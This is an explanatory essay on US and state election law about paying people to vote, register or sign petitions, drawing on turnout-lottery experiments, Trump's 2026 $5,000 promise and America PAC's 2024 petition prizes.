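# AI-run incentive campaigns for political mobilization and the limits of election law

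## What the law forbids when voters are offered money

Vote buying means giving or offering something of value in exchange for a vote for or against a particular side. Turnout buying means paying someone to vote, whichever way they vote. An adjacent act is anything a campaign pays for other than voting or registering. Campaigns in the United States, Brazil and Moldova have recently paid for adjacent acts such as signing a petition, recruiting a friend, posting a video clip or attending a class.

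Software now handles much of the work in such campaigns, from choosing whom to approach to sending the money, and AI agents may take on more of it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as messaging, search and payments. Agents can already hire people through online marketplaces, though nobody has documented one running an entire political payment scheme. The legality of such a scheme would depend on rules that lawmakers wrote with human vote brokers in mind. In the United States, some of those rules are stricter than most people expect, while others are easy to get around.

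A shop that gives a free ice cream cone on Election Day to anyone wearing an "I Voted" sticker is, on paper, committing a crime if a federal office is on the ballot. According to *What constitutes vote-buying?*, a guide from the nonprofit election newsroom Votebeat, sticker discounts are illegal, and that is why Ben & Jerry's had to start giving free cones to everyone on Election Day instead of only to voters. The cones were worth the same as before, but people no longer had to vote to get one.

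### The two federal statutes

The main rule is section 10307(c) of title 52 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed as part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. It applies to anyone who pays, offers to pay or accepts payment "either for registration to vote or for voting". An offer is a crime even if no money changes hands, and a voter who accepts payment commits the same crime as the person who pays. Paying people to turn out is a felony even if they can vote for whomever they like. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, five years in prison, or both.

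The provision applies only when a federal contest is on the ballot. The original version would have covered every election, but Congress narrowed it after members raised constitutional doubts, according to the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, *Federal Prosecution of Election Offenses* (8th ed., 2017). This requirement is weaker than it sounds, the manual explains, because a single candidate for Congress, even one running unopposed, brings the whole election under the statute. Prosecutors need not show that the payer cared about the federal race or that the payments changed any result. The department cites cases about payments for votes in races for sheriff, county commissioner and school board. Paying people to register is even easier to prosecute, because each state keeps a single roll for all its elections, so a corrupt registration always affects the federal ones.

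Federal vote-buying law does not cover an election with no federal office on the ballot, such as a city council vote in an odd year or a state judicial race in the spring. Only state law applies there, which is why the legal fight over Elon Musk's 2025 offer to Wisconsin voters centered on that state's bribery statute.

Then there is the payer's state of mind. The statute opens with the words "knowingly or willfully", but they stand right before a clause about giving false information to election officials, and the clause about payment comes much later in the same long sentence. One could doubt whether they carry over. The Justice Department assumes that they do and even writes "knowingly and willfully", which leaves its prosecutors with more to prove. In criminal law, acting willfully usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The owner of an ice cream shop may well have no idea.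 It is a harder thing to plead for a super PAC with election lawyers on retainer. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. Since a Federal Election Commission ruling in 2024, super PACs may also work closely with campaigns on registration and get-out-the-vote drives.)

The other federal crime is in section 597 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023). It punishes anyone who makes or offers an expenditure to a person "to vote or withhold his vote", or to vote for or against a candidate, and anyone who accepts one. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison, rising to two years if the violation was willful. Section 597 covers paying people not to vote, which section 10307(c) does not obviously cover. But it does not mention registration, and the Justice Department reads it as requiring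 that the payer meant to influence a federal election, so a payment aimed only at a sheriff's race would fall outside it. Because each crime has an element that the other lacks, the department treats them as separate offenses.

### What counts as payment, and why purpose decides

Almost anything with monetary value counts as payment. The Justice Department lists cash, liquor, lottery chances and welfare benefits such as food stamps, citing *United States v. Garcia* (1983), in which the defendants traded food stamps for votes for a county judge. Lottery chances matter most for modern schemes. A ticket has value before the draw, so the statute applies even if nearly everyone who entered won nothing.

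Small gifts count as well. Santa Cruz County's *Incentives for registering to vote or voting* reprints a guide for registration drives from California's secretary of state, which treats any incentive as payment, including entry to a show and "even things as seemingly innocent as cookies." In October 2024 Musk offered free admission to his talks in Pennsylvania to people who had signed his petition and voted. The election-law scholar Richard Hasen (2024) thought this was probably illegal, writing that nobody may give anything of value in exchange for a person's agreeing to vote in a federal election.

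A ride to the polls and an hour of paid leave are also worth money, but providing them is not a crime, as a federal appeals court recognized in *United States v. Lewin* (1972). The Justice Department explains that a ride makes voting easier for a person who has already decided to vote, while a bribe is meant to produce or reward that decision. To violate section 10307(c), the payer must intend to "induce or reward" at least one act needed to cast a ballot.

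A campaign may also pay people to knock on doors, even if they go on to vote, because the money is for work. But a payment for votes is illegal even if it is called a wage. In *United States v. Canales* (1984), the defense argued that the money was for campaign work. The jury inferred that it was for votes, and the appeals court upheld the conviction because the evidence allowed that inference.

Federal law treats paying a recruiter differently from paying a voter. Some states let groups pay canvassers a bounty for each registration form they bring in. Section 10307(c) does not cover the bounty, although the Justice Department complains that it tempts canvassers to forge forms. But if the canvasser shares the money with the person who registers, the payment becomes a federal crime. The same distinction applies to referral payments, which are fixed sums for each further person a participant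 brings in. Paying Ann twenty dollars for persuading Bob to register is lawful under the federal statute, but the payment becomes unlawful if she gives Bob ten of those dollars for registering.

The purpose test is harder to apply when the payment is for an act close to registering or voting. Suppose a group pays $50 for a signature on a petition, but only registered voters may collect. A person who isn't on the rolls has to register to get the $50, and paying people to register is illegal. America PAC, Musk's super PAC, attached this kind of eligibility condition to its petition payments in 2024. Under *Canales*, a jury may look past the label to what the money was really for, which hurts the payer. But most people who sign will have registered years before, and an offer made this October can hardly have induced them to do it. So a prosecutor would want evidence about the other signers,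 such as an offer timed to the registration deadline or messages telling people to register so that they could claim the money.

### State law

States write the rules for their own elections, and those rules vary a good deal. California's election code makes it a crime to pay a person to vote for or against a candidate or measure, or to stay away from the polls, but it does not ban paying people simply to turn out. A reward for voting in a purely local election there can therefore be lawful if it is open to supporters of every side. The warning about cookies is consistent with this, because it rests on the federal statute and concerns elections with a federal contest.

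Kentucky's law was stricter. The statute at issue in the Supreme Court case *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982) barred candidates for any state, county, city or district office from giving a person anything of value in return for that person's "vote or financial or moral support," and it applied even without a federal contest. Moral support is much broader than a vote, so a candidate who paid people to sign a petition endorsing him would seem to have broken the law. If the winner broke it, or others did so on his behalf with his knowledge, a court had to void his election, provided the loser had not broken it too. But the ban applied only to candidates, so it did not cover an outside group running its own petition with its own money, which is the usual arrangement now.

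Other states restrict what people can hand out at polling places. Georgia bars anyone from giving food or water to people waiting in line within a certain distance of the polls. Votebeat notes that Montana forbids candidates, their families and their campaign workers to distribute food, drink, alcohol, tobacco or anything of value at the polls, but the ban does not seem to apply to anyone else.

### Public promises and private payments

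Politicians routinely offer voters money through tax cuts, pensions and relief checks. The case that explains why this is legal began in 1979, when Carl Brown was running against Earl Hartlage for a seat on the commission of Jefferson County, Kentucky. At a televised press conference, Brown and a running mate called the part-time commissioners' $20,000 salaries outrageous and promised to lower them by $3,000 a year. They withdrew the promise four days later, after learning it might be illegal. Brown won by 10,151 votes, and Hartlage sued. The Kentucky Court of Appeals sided with Hartlage and ordered a new election. The judges reasoned that lower salaries mean lower taxes, so Brown had offered every taxpayer a financial gain in return for a vote.

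The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that a state may ban buying votes, since no democracy leaves the choice of its leaders to "a process of auction or barter". But Brown had spoken in public, where his opponent could attack the idea. The money was to come from the public treasury, not from Brown's pocket, and only after officials had approved the change. The savings would go to all taxpayers, including those who voted for Hartlage, and the promise depended on how the majority voted, not on any one person's vote. Brennan declined to turn this into a formula. The nature of the promise, its conditions, and the sizes of the audience and the group that would benefit might all matter in a harder case.

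*Yes, Vote-Buying Is Illegal. But Why?* (*The Washington Post*, 2021) applies the same reasoning to a Florida congressional candidate who had promised cash payments. It quotes the legal scholar Pamela Karlan's summary that candidates may buy votes wholesale but not retail. The difference is in the voter's incentives. Someone privately offered $50 to vote gets the money only if she votes. A public promise of $50 for every citizen may lead her to vote for the politician who made it, but her own ballot has almost no effect on whether she gets the money.

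The biggest test of that distinction came in September 2026, when President Donald Trump promised $5,000 to every adult American if his party kept both chambers of Congress. He told the Republican midterm convention in Dallas: "If the Republicans win, you win with us and you get $5,000." Sullivan, Stempel and Ahmed reported for Reuters that about 240 million people would have qualified, at a cost of $1.2 trillion, and that Congress would have had to approve the spending. They considered Brown's promise comparable.

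Most of Brennan's reasons also apply to Trump's offer. The offer was public, the money was the government's, and Democrats and people who never vote would have received the same check. In *Trump tries to bribe Americans to vote Republican* (Cooper, 2026), the attorney John Day calls the plan legal on this ground. In *How anti-bribery laws apply to Trump’s promise of $5,000 payments* (2026), the political scientist Sarat similarly argues that a bribe is an offer of money to a particular person, and that Trump had not singled out any voter or group of voters.

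Others disagreed. *Auctioning Democracy* (Swartz, Seavey and Barazia, 2026) argued that the pledge could violate federal criminal law. Hilden (2026), in *Presidential immunity won’t save Trump from his latest crime*, reported that the former US attorney Barbara McQuade pointed to section 597 and noted that prosecutors would have five years to bring a case. Section 597 covers offers, so it is no defense that Trump might never have paid. The main objection remains that the statute concerns money given to a person to vote, or to vote a certain way, and citizens would have received the $5,000 whether or not they voted.

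A better argument against the promise is that the policy itself did not require the condition attached to it, a Republican victory in November. Brown could cut salaries only if he won, so "if elected" described how he would do it. Trump was already president and Republicans held both chambers, so they could have tried to pass the payment in September, though narrow majorities and a short calendar made that hard. The condition therefore looks more like a request for votes in exchange for the payment than a prediction of when it could pass. This probably doesn't make the promise a crime, but it does put it closer to Brennan's hard cases than a salary cut was.

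Trump's later promises came closer still to what the law forbids. In October, according to the magazine Reason, he told a rally in Kentucky that the government would invest $100 million in a drug manufacturer's plant in the state if Republicans won, and said to the party's Senate candidate there, "you have to win, Andy. Otherwise, forget it." The money was again public, and nobody could have earned a share of it by voting. But the group that stood to gain was a single state, and Brennan's list included the size of the group.

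Trump repeated the $5,000 promise in his last speech of the campaign, but Democrats won both the House and the Senate the next day, so no payment came due (Gioino, 2026, *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*). In an earlier Economist/YouGov survey, 57 percent of registered voters had doubted that he would deliver.

### Why ban a voluntary trade?

Vote buying can be a voluntary trade between adults, so a ban on it needs justifying. The Justice Department says section 10307(c) rests on three premises: people are free not to vote, those who do vote have a right not to have their ballots diluted by bought ones, and the choice of national leaders should not become a contest over who can pay the most voters.

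Hasen sorted the wider debate into arguments from equality, efficiency and inalienability in his law-review article "Vote Buying" (2000). The equality argument is that most sellers would be poor and most buyers rich, so political power would follow wealth even more closely than it already does.

The efficiency argument against vote buying is that someone who pays for an election usually expects to recover the money through contracts, subsidies or friendly regulation, at public expense. A single vote almost never decides anything, so sellers give up next to nothing and accept a low price, while the burden of whatever policy follows falls on millions of people who had no part in the sale. This weakens the defense an economist might offer, that voluntary trades tend to leave both sides better off and that a market would let people who care a great deal about an issue buy votes from people who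 don't care at all.

The inalienability argument holds that a citizen votes partly on behalf of everyone else and so has no more right to sell a vote than a juror has to sell a verdict. This can't mean that voters must be selfless. In *Brown v. Hartlage* the Supreme Court called personal benefit a reputable reason for a vote, so long as the benefit comes through the normal processes of government.

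These objections apply better to vote buying than to turnout buying. A payment offered to everyone, whichever candidate they choose, buys no policy for the payer. Since poorer citizens vote less, it might even make the electorate more equal. The objections apply only in part to related acts such as signing a petition. Few people think of a signature as something held in trust for the community, but the worry about a spending contest applies fully to paid signatures.

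### What a buyer can check

Federal law nonetheless treats the two kinds of payment alike, and the secret ballot is a practical reason to do so. A voter can take the money and vote for the other side without the buyer ever knowing, a difficulty called the monitoring problem. The political scientist Kenneth Greene, whose work on vote buying appears in the Kansas Press Association's *Offering cash for votes is quite common throughout history* (2026), calls the secret ballot an escape hatch. He finds that it works as long as voters trust it, and that they trust it more when they see poll watchers from more than one party. Across 57 elections in 10 countries, he found that attempts to buy votes had, on average, no detectable influence. He attributes this partly to secrecy, but also to party loyalties that most people value more than the gift and to brokers' difficulty finding the few who are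 open to an offer.

In the United States, the voter file is a public list of who is registered and which elections they voted in, though not how they voted. Anyone who pays a person to vote can therefore check afterwards whether they did.

In "Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?" (2008), Simeon Nichter argues that a party that can see who voted but not how gets the most from its money by paying supporters who might otherwise stay home, because it already knows how they will vote. Nichter reanalyzed survey data from Argentina that an earlier study had read as evidence of vote buying. The rewards had gone mostly to strong supporters, not to the mild opponents a vote buyer would want to win over, so turnout buying fitted the data better.

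A payment with neutral terms can still favor one side. An offer of $50 to anyone who votes, for any candidate, helps one side if only that side's supporters hear about it, and the more accurately a campaign can pick its audience, the less it matters that the ballot is secret. Acts related to voting are easier to monitor than voting itself. A petition carries a name and address, a video clip has a public view count, and an organizing app logs every friend a participant contacts. A campaign that pays for these acts can confirm that they were done, and it can also identify its supporters from their signatures on the right petition. It can then check the voter file to see whether they voted.

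## Turnout lotteries: Los Angeles in 2015 and the field experiments

Anyone with a list of who voted can also hold a raffle that enters every voter on it. In April 2015 the Southwest Voter Registration Education Project, a nonprofit that works to raise Latino turnout, announced that it would pay $25,000 to one person picked at random from everyone who voted in the May 19 race for the District 5 seat on the Los Angeles school board. The scheme became known as the Voteria, a play on *lotería*, the Spanish word for lottery.

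District 5 covered a heavily Latino part of southeastern Los Angeles, along with the Silver Lake and Los Feliz neighborhoods. Clough (2015) reported in *Can a $25,000 giveaway increase voter turnout in District 5?* that supporters of the candidates had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the race, yet only 12 percent of registered voters voted in the March primary. "No one voted," the nonprofit's president, Antonio Gonzalez, told The Philadelphia Citizen, a news site that soon copied his idea.

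A supporter of any candidate could win the prize, but the conventional wisdom was that higher Latino turnout would help Ref Rodriguez, "a Latino candidate with a Latino surname," according to Big Education Ape's *Nonprofit hopes $25,000 prize lures L.A. schools' District 5 voters* (2015). One critic wrote to ask why the group had not offered an equivalent prize elsewhere.

### Why it was lawful then and would be a crime now

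The ballot had no federal contest on it, and California did not then ban paying people simply to turn out. In *Incentivizing participation would increase voter turnout and political information* (2012), the political scientist Victoria Shineman counted only two states, California and Alaska, that allowed such payments in their state and local contests.

California candidates had already used this gap in the law. Elihu Harris, a mayor of Oakland, offered a free chicken dinner to anyone who could show a ballot receipt. Critics accused him of sending flyers about the offer only to neighborhoods that were mostly African-American, and he lost. Another candidate, Mike Gipson, raffled $250 gift cards. Debra Bowen, the state's chief elections officer at the time, said the practice seemed to be legal but probably shouldn't be.

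Ten years after the Voteria, the legislature adopted her view. The state senate passed the bill, SB 398, by 38 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 398* (2025). Since January 1, 2026, the California Elections Code's *§ 18107.5* (2025) has made it a crime to pay or offer to pay someone to vote or register, and a chance in a prize drawing counts as payment. The law now covers purely local elections, so a new Voteria would be illegal even if the ballot had only a school board seat. The maximum fine is $10,000, and a court can add imprisonment, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills curbing billionaire influence on elections* (2025).

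The new section also covers any payment that depends on a person's registration status, which is a bigger change than the lottery ban. It would seem to cover a group that pays only registered voters to sign a petition, and prosecutors would not have to show that the group wanted anyone to register. The section exempts rides to the polls, time off work and compensation from a government body, so a California city could apparently still run a lottery.

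### Why the Los Angeles result shows so little

The day after the election, the Associated Press (2015) put turnout in District 5 at 8.5 percent, or about 23,000 ballots, with some still to count. Turnout in two other school board districts stood at 9.2 and 5.9 percent.

Turnout was therefore running below the March figure of 12 percent, but that does not show that the lottery failed. Its effect is the difference between actual turnout and what District 5 turnout would have been on May 19 without a prize, which nobody can observe. Supporters of candidates who lost in March had less reason to vote in May, and the campaigns and public attention had also changed. Without the lottery, turnout might have been 7 percent or 9 percent.

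A rise in turnout would also have proved little. The nonprofit stepped in because turnout had been very low, and an unusually low turnout tends to be followed by a somewhat higher one whatever anyone does, an effect called regression to the mean. The neighboring districts are a poor comparison too, because there were only two of them and they had different candidates and campaigns. Gonzalez himself said it was too soon to know whether the prize had worked.

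An editor's note in The Philadelphia Citizen claimed a much larger effect, with turnout rising from 46 to 80 percent among people who had heard of the lottery. The prize can't have caused that increase. If 80 percent of those who had heard of it voted, and turnout in the district was around 9 percent, then at most about one in nine registered voters had heard of it. Those who had were mostly people who follow school board races closely and already vote in them.

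The money went to Ivan Rojas, a 35-year-old security guard from Huntington Park. He wondered whether the news was a hoax, according to LAist's *$25,000 goes to LAUSD board election lottery winner*.

In November 2015 The Citizen held its own lottery, offering $10,000 to a randomly chosen Philadelphia voter, as Philadelphia magazine's *Philly Citizen to Award $10,000 to Randomly Selected Philly Voter* reported. If Shineman's count of states was right, Pennsylvania forbade paying for turnout, so this prize stood on weaker legal ground than the one in Los Angeles. Like the Los Angeles lottery, it is limited as evidence because it covered one city and one election and had no comparison group.

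Arizona's earlier "Voter Reward" proposal would have entered every voter in a much larger drawing, for $1 million, after each general election. The Nation's *Bribing–Or Rewarding–People To Vote?* noted that supporters would first have to change the state law against paying people to vote. They put the proposal on the 2006 ballot, where it won only 33.4 percent of the vote. Every general election in Arizona includes a race for the U.S. House, so the drawing would also have had to comply with the federal ban.

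### Experiments that assign the offer at random

Random assignment avoids the problem with the Los Angeles lottery. If researchers randomly choose who hears about a prize, the two groups are alike on average in every other way, so a gap in turnout too large to be chance must come from the offer.

The law makes it hard to test turnout lotteries in real American elections, so La Raja and Schaffner (2022), in *A cash lottery increases voter turnout*, used a student government election at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in February 2019. Of the 22,680 undergraduates on their list, 15,123 received nothing. Another 3,778 received two emails from a political science professor urging them to vote. The remaining 3,779 received the same emails, which also told them that five voters from their group would win $300 each. Neither version linked to the voting site, so students had to find it themselves.

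Turnout was 15.9 percent among students who got no email, 18.0 percent among those the professor only encouraged to vote, and 21.9 percent among those he told about the raffle. The lottery's effect is the difference between the two emailed groups, 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 5.7). Among students who opened an email, the difference was 6.5 points, but this estimate is less reliable because fewer students opened the lottery email (68.4 percent against 72.2), so the two groups of openers may differ.

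Guaranteed cash had about the same effect as raffle tickets, but for a far larger sum. In an experiment by the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos, residents of two California towns received nonpartisan mail that promised $2, $10 or $25 for voting, with the amount set at random. According to La Raja and Schaffner's summary of his results, each additional $10 raised the chance of voting by 1.5 percentage points. In one municipal election, the $25 offer raised turnout from 14.9 to 19.2 percent. The students could vote from a laptop over three days, so the comparison doesn't show that raffle tickets work better than cash.

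Shineman got a much bigger result in the San Francisco city election of November 2011. She surveyed 349 people before and after the election and gave a randomly chosen half of them a prepaid $25 Visa card, which she would activate only if they voted. According to the city's voter records, turnout was 44.6 percent in the baseline group and over 80 percent among people with the card. But the card came with a registration form, a guide to the ways of casting a ballot and two reminder emails, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 35-point gain was due to the money. Her subjects had also agreed to take part in a study of the election, which makes them an unusual group.

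The fourth experiment points the other way. Every year the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul let residents vote on which public projects to fund, a process called participatory budgeting. *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment* (Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon, 2017) randomly assigned 43,384 people who had voted online in the previous two years to four equal groups for the June 2014 vote. One group received no messages, and 22.6 percent of its members voted online. The others got emails and a text message. Compared with the first group, plain information about the vote raised turnout by 5.5 percentage points. Messages that also appealed to voters to make government work on their own priorities raised it by 4.7 points, and messages that also announced a raffle for one million reais raised it by only 3.9. The 1.6-point difference between the raffle and information alone is unlikely to be due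 to chance.

This experiment tested the effect of mentioning a lottery rather than of holding one, because the state had already opened the raffle to all voters and people in every group could win. *Supplementary Materials for A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment* describes other flaws in the design. Because of a mix-up between government departments, the lottery group received one email too many. The extra email should, if anything, have raised turnout, so it does not explain the weak result. The researchers also couldn't check who had voted on paper, and some of the extra online votes may have come from people who would otherwise have gone to a polling station.

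### What an additional voter costs

A payment for turnout goes to everyone who votes, including the many who would have voted anyway. About 19 of every 100 people who received Panagopoulos's $25 offer voted, which would cost about $480 if all of them claimed the money. Only about four of the 19 were additional voters, so each one cost around $112, before postage. The same calculation for Shineman's cards gives about $57 per additional voter, excluding the registration packets.

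A lottery avoids this because the prize stays the same however many people vote. La Raja and Schaffner estimated a cost of $1.58 per additional voter, but they extrapolated that figure by assuming that the same $1,500 in prizes, offered to the whole campus, would have had the same effect on every student. In the experiment, the prizes brought out about 149 additional voters, at roughly $10 each. Offering the same five prizes to the whole campus would also have lowered the average value of a ballot from about $1.81 to about 28 cents. Students may not care, since few people work out the value of a raffle ticket, but nobody has tested this.

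Election Day festivals are a useful comparison because they offer something of value whether or not people vote. Elizabeth Addonizio, Donald Green and James Glaser randomly chose which of 38 precincts in 14 places would have a festival near the polls. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Election Day Festivals on Voter Turnout*, the festivals offered free food and music to everyone and were advertised in the week before. They cost $26,630 and brought out an estimated 960 more voters, or $28 per additional voter. J-PAL compares this with about $20 for door-to-door canvassing and $60 for direct mail.

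| Method | Gain in turnout | Cost per additional voter |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle for five $300 prizes, student election | 3.9 points | about $10, prizes only |
| $25 in cash, city election | 4.3 points | about $112, payments only |
| $25 card with registration help and reminders | about 35 points | about $57, payments only |
| Election Day festival, where about 10 percent vote | 2.6 points | $28 |
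| Door-to-door canvassing | varies | about $20 |
| Direct mail | varies | about $60 |

The figures span more than a decade of prices, and the top three exclude staff time. Even so, a plain cash offer looks like poor value. It would look worse in a high-turnout election, because more of the money would go to people who would have voted anyway. Festivals become cheaper per additional voter as turnout rises, and J-PAL estimates a cost of $11 where half the electorate votes.

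Campaigns can raise turnout without rewards by sending mail that plays on the fear of being seen not to vote, for instance by reminding people that turnout is public record. *Social pressure and voter turnout*, a set of unsigned notes on adambrown.info, puts the cost of this mail at about $1.93 per vote. If that is anywhere near right, a campaign that only wants more votes has little reason to pay people to vote.

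### Who responds

Conventional mobilization mostly brings out the kinds of people who already vote. Fowler concluded in a Harvard dissertation on turnout that such efforts do little to reduce inequality at the polls and may even worsen it. Payment might work differently, since money should matter most to people who have little of it and feel no great duty to vote.

The Massachusetts experiment gives this some support. The lottery raised turnout by 7.6 points among first-generation students, whose parents had no bachelor's degree, and by 2.8 points among the rest. First-generation students' turnout was only one point lower than other students' in the lottery group, compared with about five points lower in the other two groups. But the experiment included just 1,026 first-generation students, and La Raja and Schaffner could not be 95 percent confident that the two effects differed. White and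 non-white students responded almost identically.

The Rio Grande do Sul experiment shows the opposite end of the same pattern. Everyone in it had voted online before, and such people seem to need reminders more than rewards. This interpretation is a guess based on two very different elections, but it is the best available.

Shineman quizzed her subjects after the election to test the common objection that people who need paying to vote will vote carelessly. Those with the card were better at placing candidates ideologically, more likely to have watched the debates and better at explaining the city's ranked ballot. It seems that once people expected to vote, they found out what they were voting on. People who abstain can still care about their vote. Tontrup and Morton found in *Abstinence is Not Indifference* that students at the University of Münster valued their right to vote in a student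 election even when they had no plan to use it.

*Pay the Voter* (Albright, 2025) bases its case for public payments on the hope that they would draw in lower-income voters and so shift policy away from the preferences of the rich. So far, the only evidence that payments would do this comes from one student election.

### Does payment weaken civic duty?

Economists call it crowding out when a reward weakens the unpaid motive for doing something. The classic example is Richard Titmuss's 1970 argument that paying blood donors undermined their sense of duty. The worry in elections is that rewards will lead people who see voting as an obligation to see it as badly paid work.

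The turnout totals in these experiments already include any crowding out of voters' sense of duty, and the money still raised turnout in Massachusetts and California. Panagopoulos looked for crowding out and found no evidence of it. In Brazil, where messages that mentioned the raffle did worse than those that didn't, Peixoto and his coauthors list crowding out as one possible reason, along with spam filters and distrust. Distrust is quite plausible, since Rojas suspected a hoax even after he had won, and the Massachusetts students were less willing to open an email with "$300" in the subject line.

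*Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2025) offers a theory of when payment crowds out the motivation to help others. People like to show others that they are generous. An unpaid donation to charity shows this clearly, but a paid one doesn't, because onlookers may think the donor gave for the money. Other acts, such as getting vaccinated, don't send a clear signal even when unpaid. People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as their neighbors, so onlookers can already suspect self-interest, and payment takes nothing away. The paper's experiments supported its prediction that payment would not crowd out motivation in such mixed cases.

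It is unclear which kind of act voting is. Voters can hardly expect to gain from casting one ballot, so voting looks like charity and the "I Voted" sticker like a donor's badge. If so, the theory predicts that payment will crowd out the motive to vote. But many people say they vote for lower taxes or a bigger pension, and if their neighbors believe them, the motive is mixed and payment should be harmless.

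Even for vaccination, the evidence conflicts. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant adults. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when asked to consider a payment. Mentioning money also lowered belief that the vaccine was safe by 9 points. Some of this is probably specific to medicine, where an offer of cash can suggest a hidden risk. Voting carries no such risk, but an unexpected offer of money to vote may well look like a scam.

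Rewards for voting might make habitual voters less enthusiastic. In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025), researchers rewarded people for giving up to a fixed threshold, and those who had been giving more than that cut their donations by 13 percent. Habitual voters are the closest equivalent in an election. They can cast only one ballot each, so turnout figures would miss any loss of enthusiasm that didn't stop them from voting. It might appear instead in whether they volunteer or donate to a campaign, which none of the turnout experiments measured.

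### Partisan, repeated and targeted offers

In all four experiments the offer came from researchers or a state government, and no offer asked for support for any side. A campaign's offer could work differently, because people might feel they owed the campaign something, or they might take offense and vote against it. The closest evidence is from Brazil, where officials matched ballots to experimental groups without revealing who had cast them. The groups chose much the same priorities. But the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more between the additional voters and the regular ones, and people were choosing among public works, not candidates.

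Repeated payment is almost as poorly understood. In a follow-up to the San Francisco experiment, Shineman (2013), in *A Critical Test of Habitual Voting and Residual Mobilization*, checked whether the people she had mobilized in 2011 voted in the 2012 general election. Motivating them to vote once did not by itself make them more likely to vote again. Turnout was higher only among those for whom the first experience had also made later voting or learning about politics easier. Registering, for example, makes later voting easier because most people need to do it only once. By contrast, research that Shineman cites found that people who received social-pressure appeals went on voting more in later elections. A campaign that relied on cash might have to pay again for each election.

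People may also come to expect payment. The blockchain project Optimism gave tokens to people who had taken part in its online governance. *The Effects of Retroactive Rewards on Participating in Online Governance*, a study of about a million accounts published by a blockchain investor, found that the announcement alone led many more holders to delegate their voting power in anticipation of future rewards. Receiving a reward also increased later participation. However, these people held a financial asset, so it is unsurprising that money motivated them.

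No researcher in these experiments used predictions of who would respond to decide whom to pay or how much. Panagopoulos varied the amount, but at random. An average gain of 3.9 points may combine the responses of people whom $300 would certainly bring to the polls and others whom it would put off, and a campaign able to tell them apart could spend its money much better. La Raja and Schaffner could not have tried this because the student government was worried about privacy, so the university gave them only the number of voters in each group.

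## America PAC's petition payments and million-dollar prizes in 2024

On October 7, 2024, four weeks before the presidential election, Elon Musk's super PAC, America PAC, opened an online "Petition in Favor of Free Speech and the Right to Bear Arms." The PAC was working to elect Donald Trump, but signers only had to pledge their support for the First and Second Amendments. It offered people $47 for each voter they referred who signed. Both the referrer and the signer had to be registered to vote in one of seven closely contested states: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

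The offer grew twice in the next twelve days. By October 17 Musk was offering registered voters in Pennsylvania $100 for signing and another $100 for each Pennsylvania voter they referred. His post drew 47.8 million views, according to the complaint in *Doe v. America PAC* (2025), a lawsuit over unpaid money. In the other six states the PAC still paid only for referrals.

At an event in Harrisburg on October 19, Musk announced that the PAC would be "awarding a million dollars, randomly, every day from now until the election." He called John Dreher up from the audience, remarked that "John had no idea," and gave him an oversized check. "The only thing we ask," Musk told him, was that he act as a spokesperson for America PAC. *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. America PAC and Elon Musk* (2024), the complaint that Philadelphia District Attorney Larry Krasner filed to try to stop the giveaway,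 describes the event. The PAC went on to name 18 recipients.

### What America PAC got for its money

To sign the petition, people gave their name, email address, mailing address and cell phone number, and could add the name of whoever had referred them. According to *$47 for the 47th Presidency* (Rice, 2024), the campaign finance lawyer Brendan Fischer described the scheme as "spending money for voter data," something campaigns do all the time.

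The payments probably made the data more accurate than a petition's usually is. People who sign for nothing have little reason to give a current address. The PAC promised to check both the signer's and the referrer's details before paying, and it paid by mailed check, so a wrong address could cost the signer the money. Anyone owed $600 or more also had to send in a signed W-9, a tax form that includes their taxpayer number. Six referrals in Pennsylvania, or 13 elsewhere, reached that threshold.

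The eligibility condition was useful for the same purpose because every eligible signer had an entry in the voter file, and the PAC could attach a phone number and a likely political leaning to that entry.

Each signer could name only one referrer, so the records also formed something like a family tree of who had recruited whom. A campaign can use such a tree to learn whose requests people respond to, as well as whom to contact. Rice reports that Musk had told a meeting of wealthy conservatives that the most important thing they could do was ask two people to support Trump and urge those two to ask two more. The PAC's referral payments rewarded each link in that chain and left the PAC with a record of it.

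The PAC promised on the petition page to use cell phone numbers only to confirm signers' identity, but it set no limits on using or selling their other information. It counted more than a million signers by late October, over 280,000 of them in Pennsylvania. Nobody outside the PAC has documented what it did with the records after that.

The million-dollar prizes would have cost $18 million in all, or less than $18 per signer, and they brought publicity as well as signatures. Musk said in Harrisburg that he had asked himself, "How do we get people to know about it?" By the time Krasner sued nine days later, videos of the first two recipients had drawn 27 million and 10.9 million views on X, which Musk owns.

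### The registered-voter condition

Fischer thought the original $47 offer was probably legal because it paid the recruiter, not the signer. Hasen also thought it was legal. Claire Woodall, who used to run Milwaukee's elections, doubted it was legal under Wisconsin's bribery statute, because recruiters were paid only if the signer was registered to vote.

The later offers were legally riskier because signers stood to gain. Votebeat reported that Hasen called the daily prize "clearly illegal." According to *Elon Musk is being sued for allegedly not paying swing state voters* (Rogelberg, 2025), he objected that only registered voters were eligible. The $100 and the chance at $1 million could therefore have been inducements to register, and federal law forbids such inducements.

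Pennsylvanians could register to vote until October 21, the day the PAC originally planned to close the petition. As Krasner pointed out, the PAC's first three million-dollar recipients all came from Pennsylvania in the days before that deadline. The PAC then kept the petition open until November 5. Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada let people register as late as Election Day, so people there could hear about the prize, register and enter at any point in the campaign's last two weeks.

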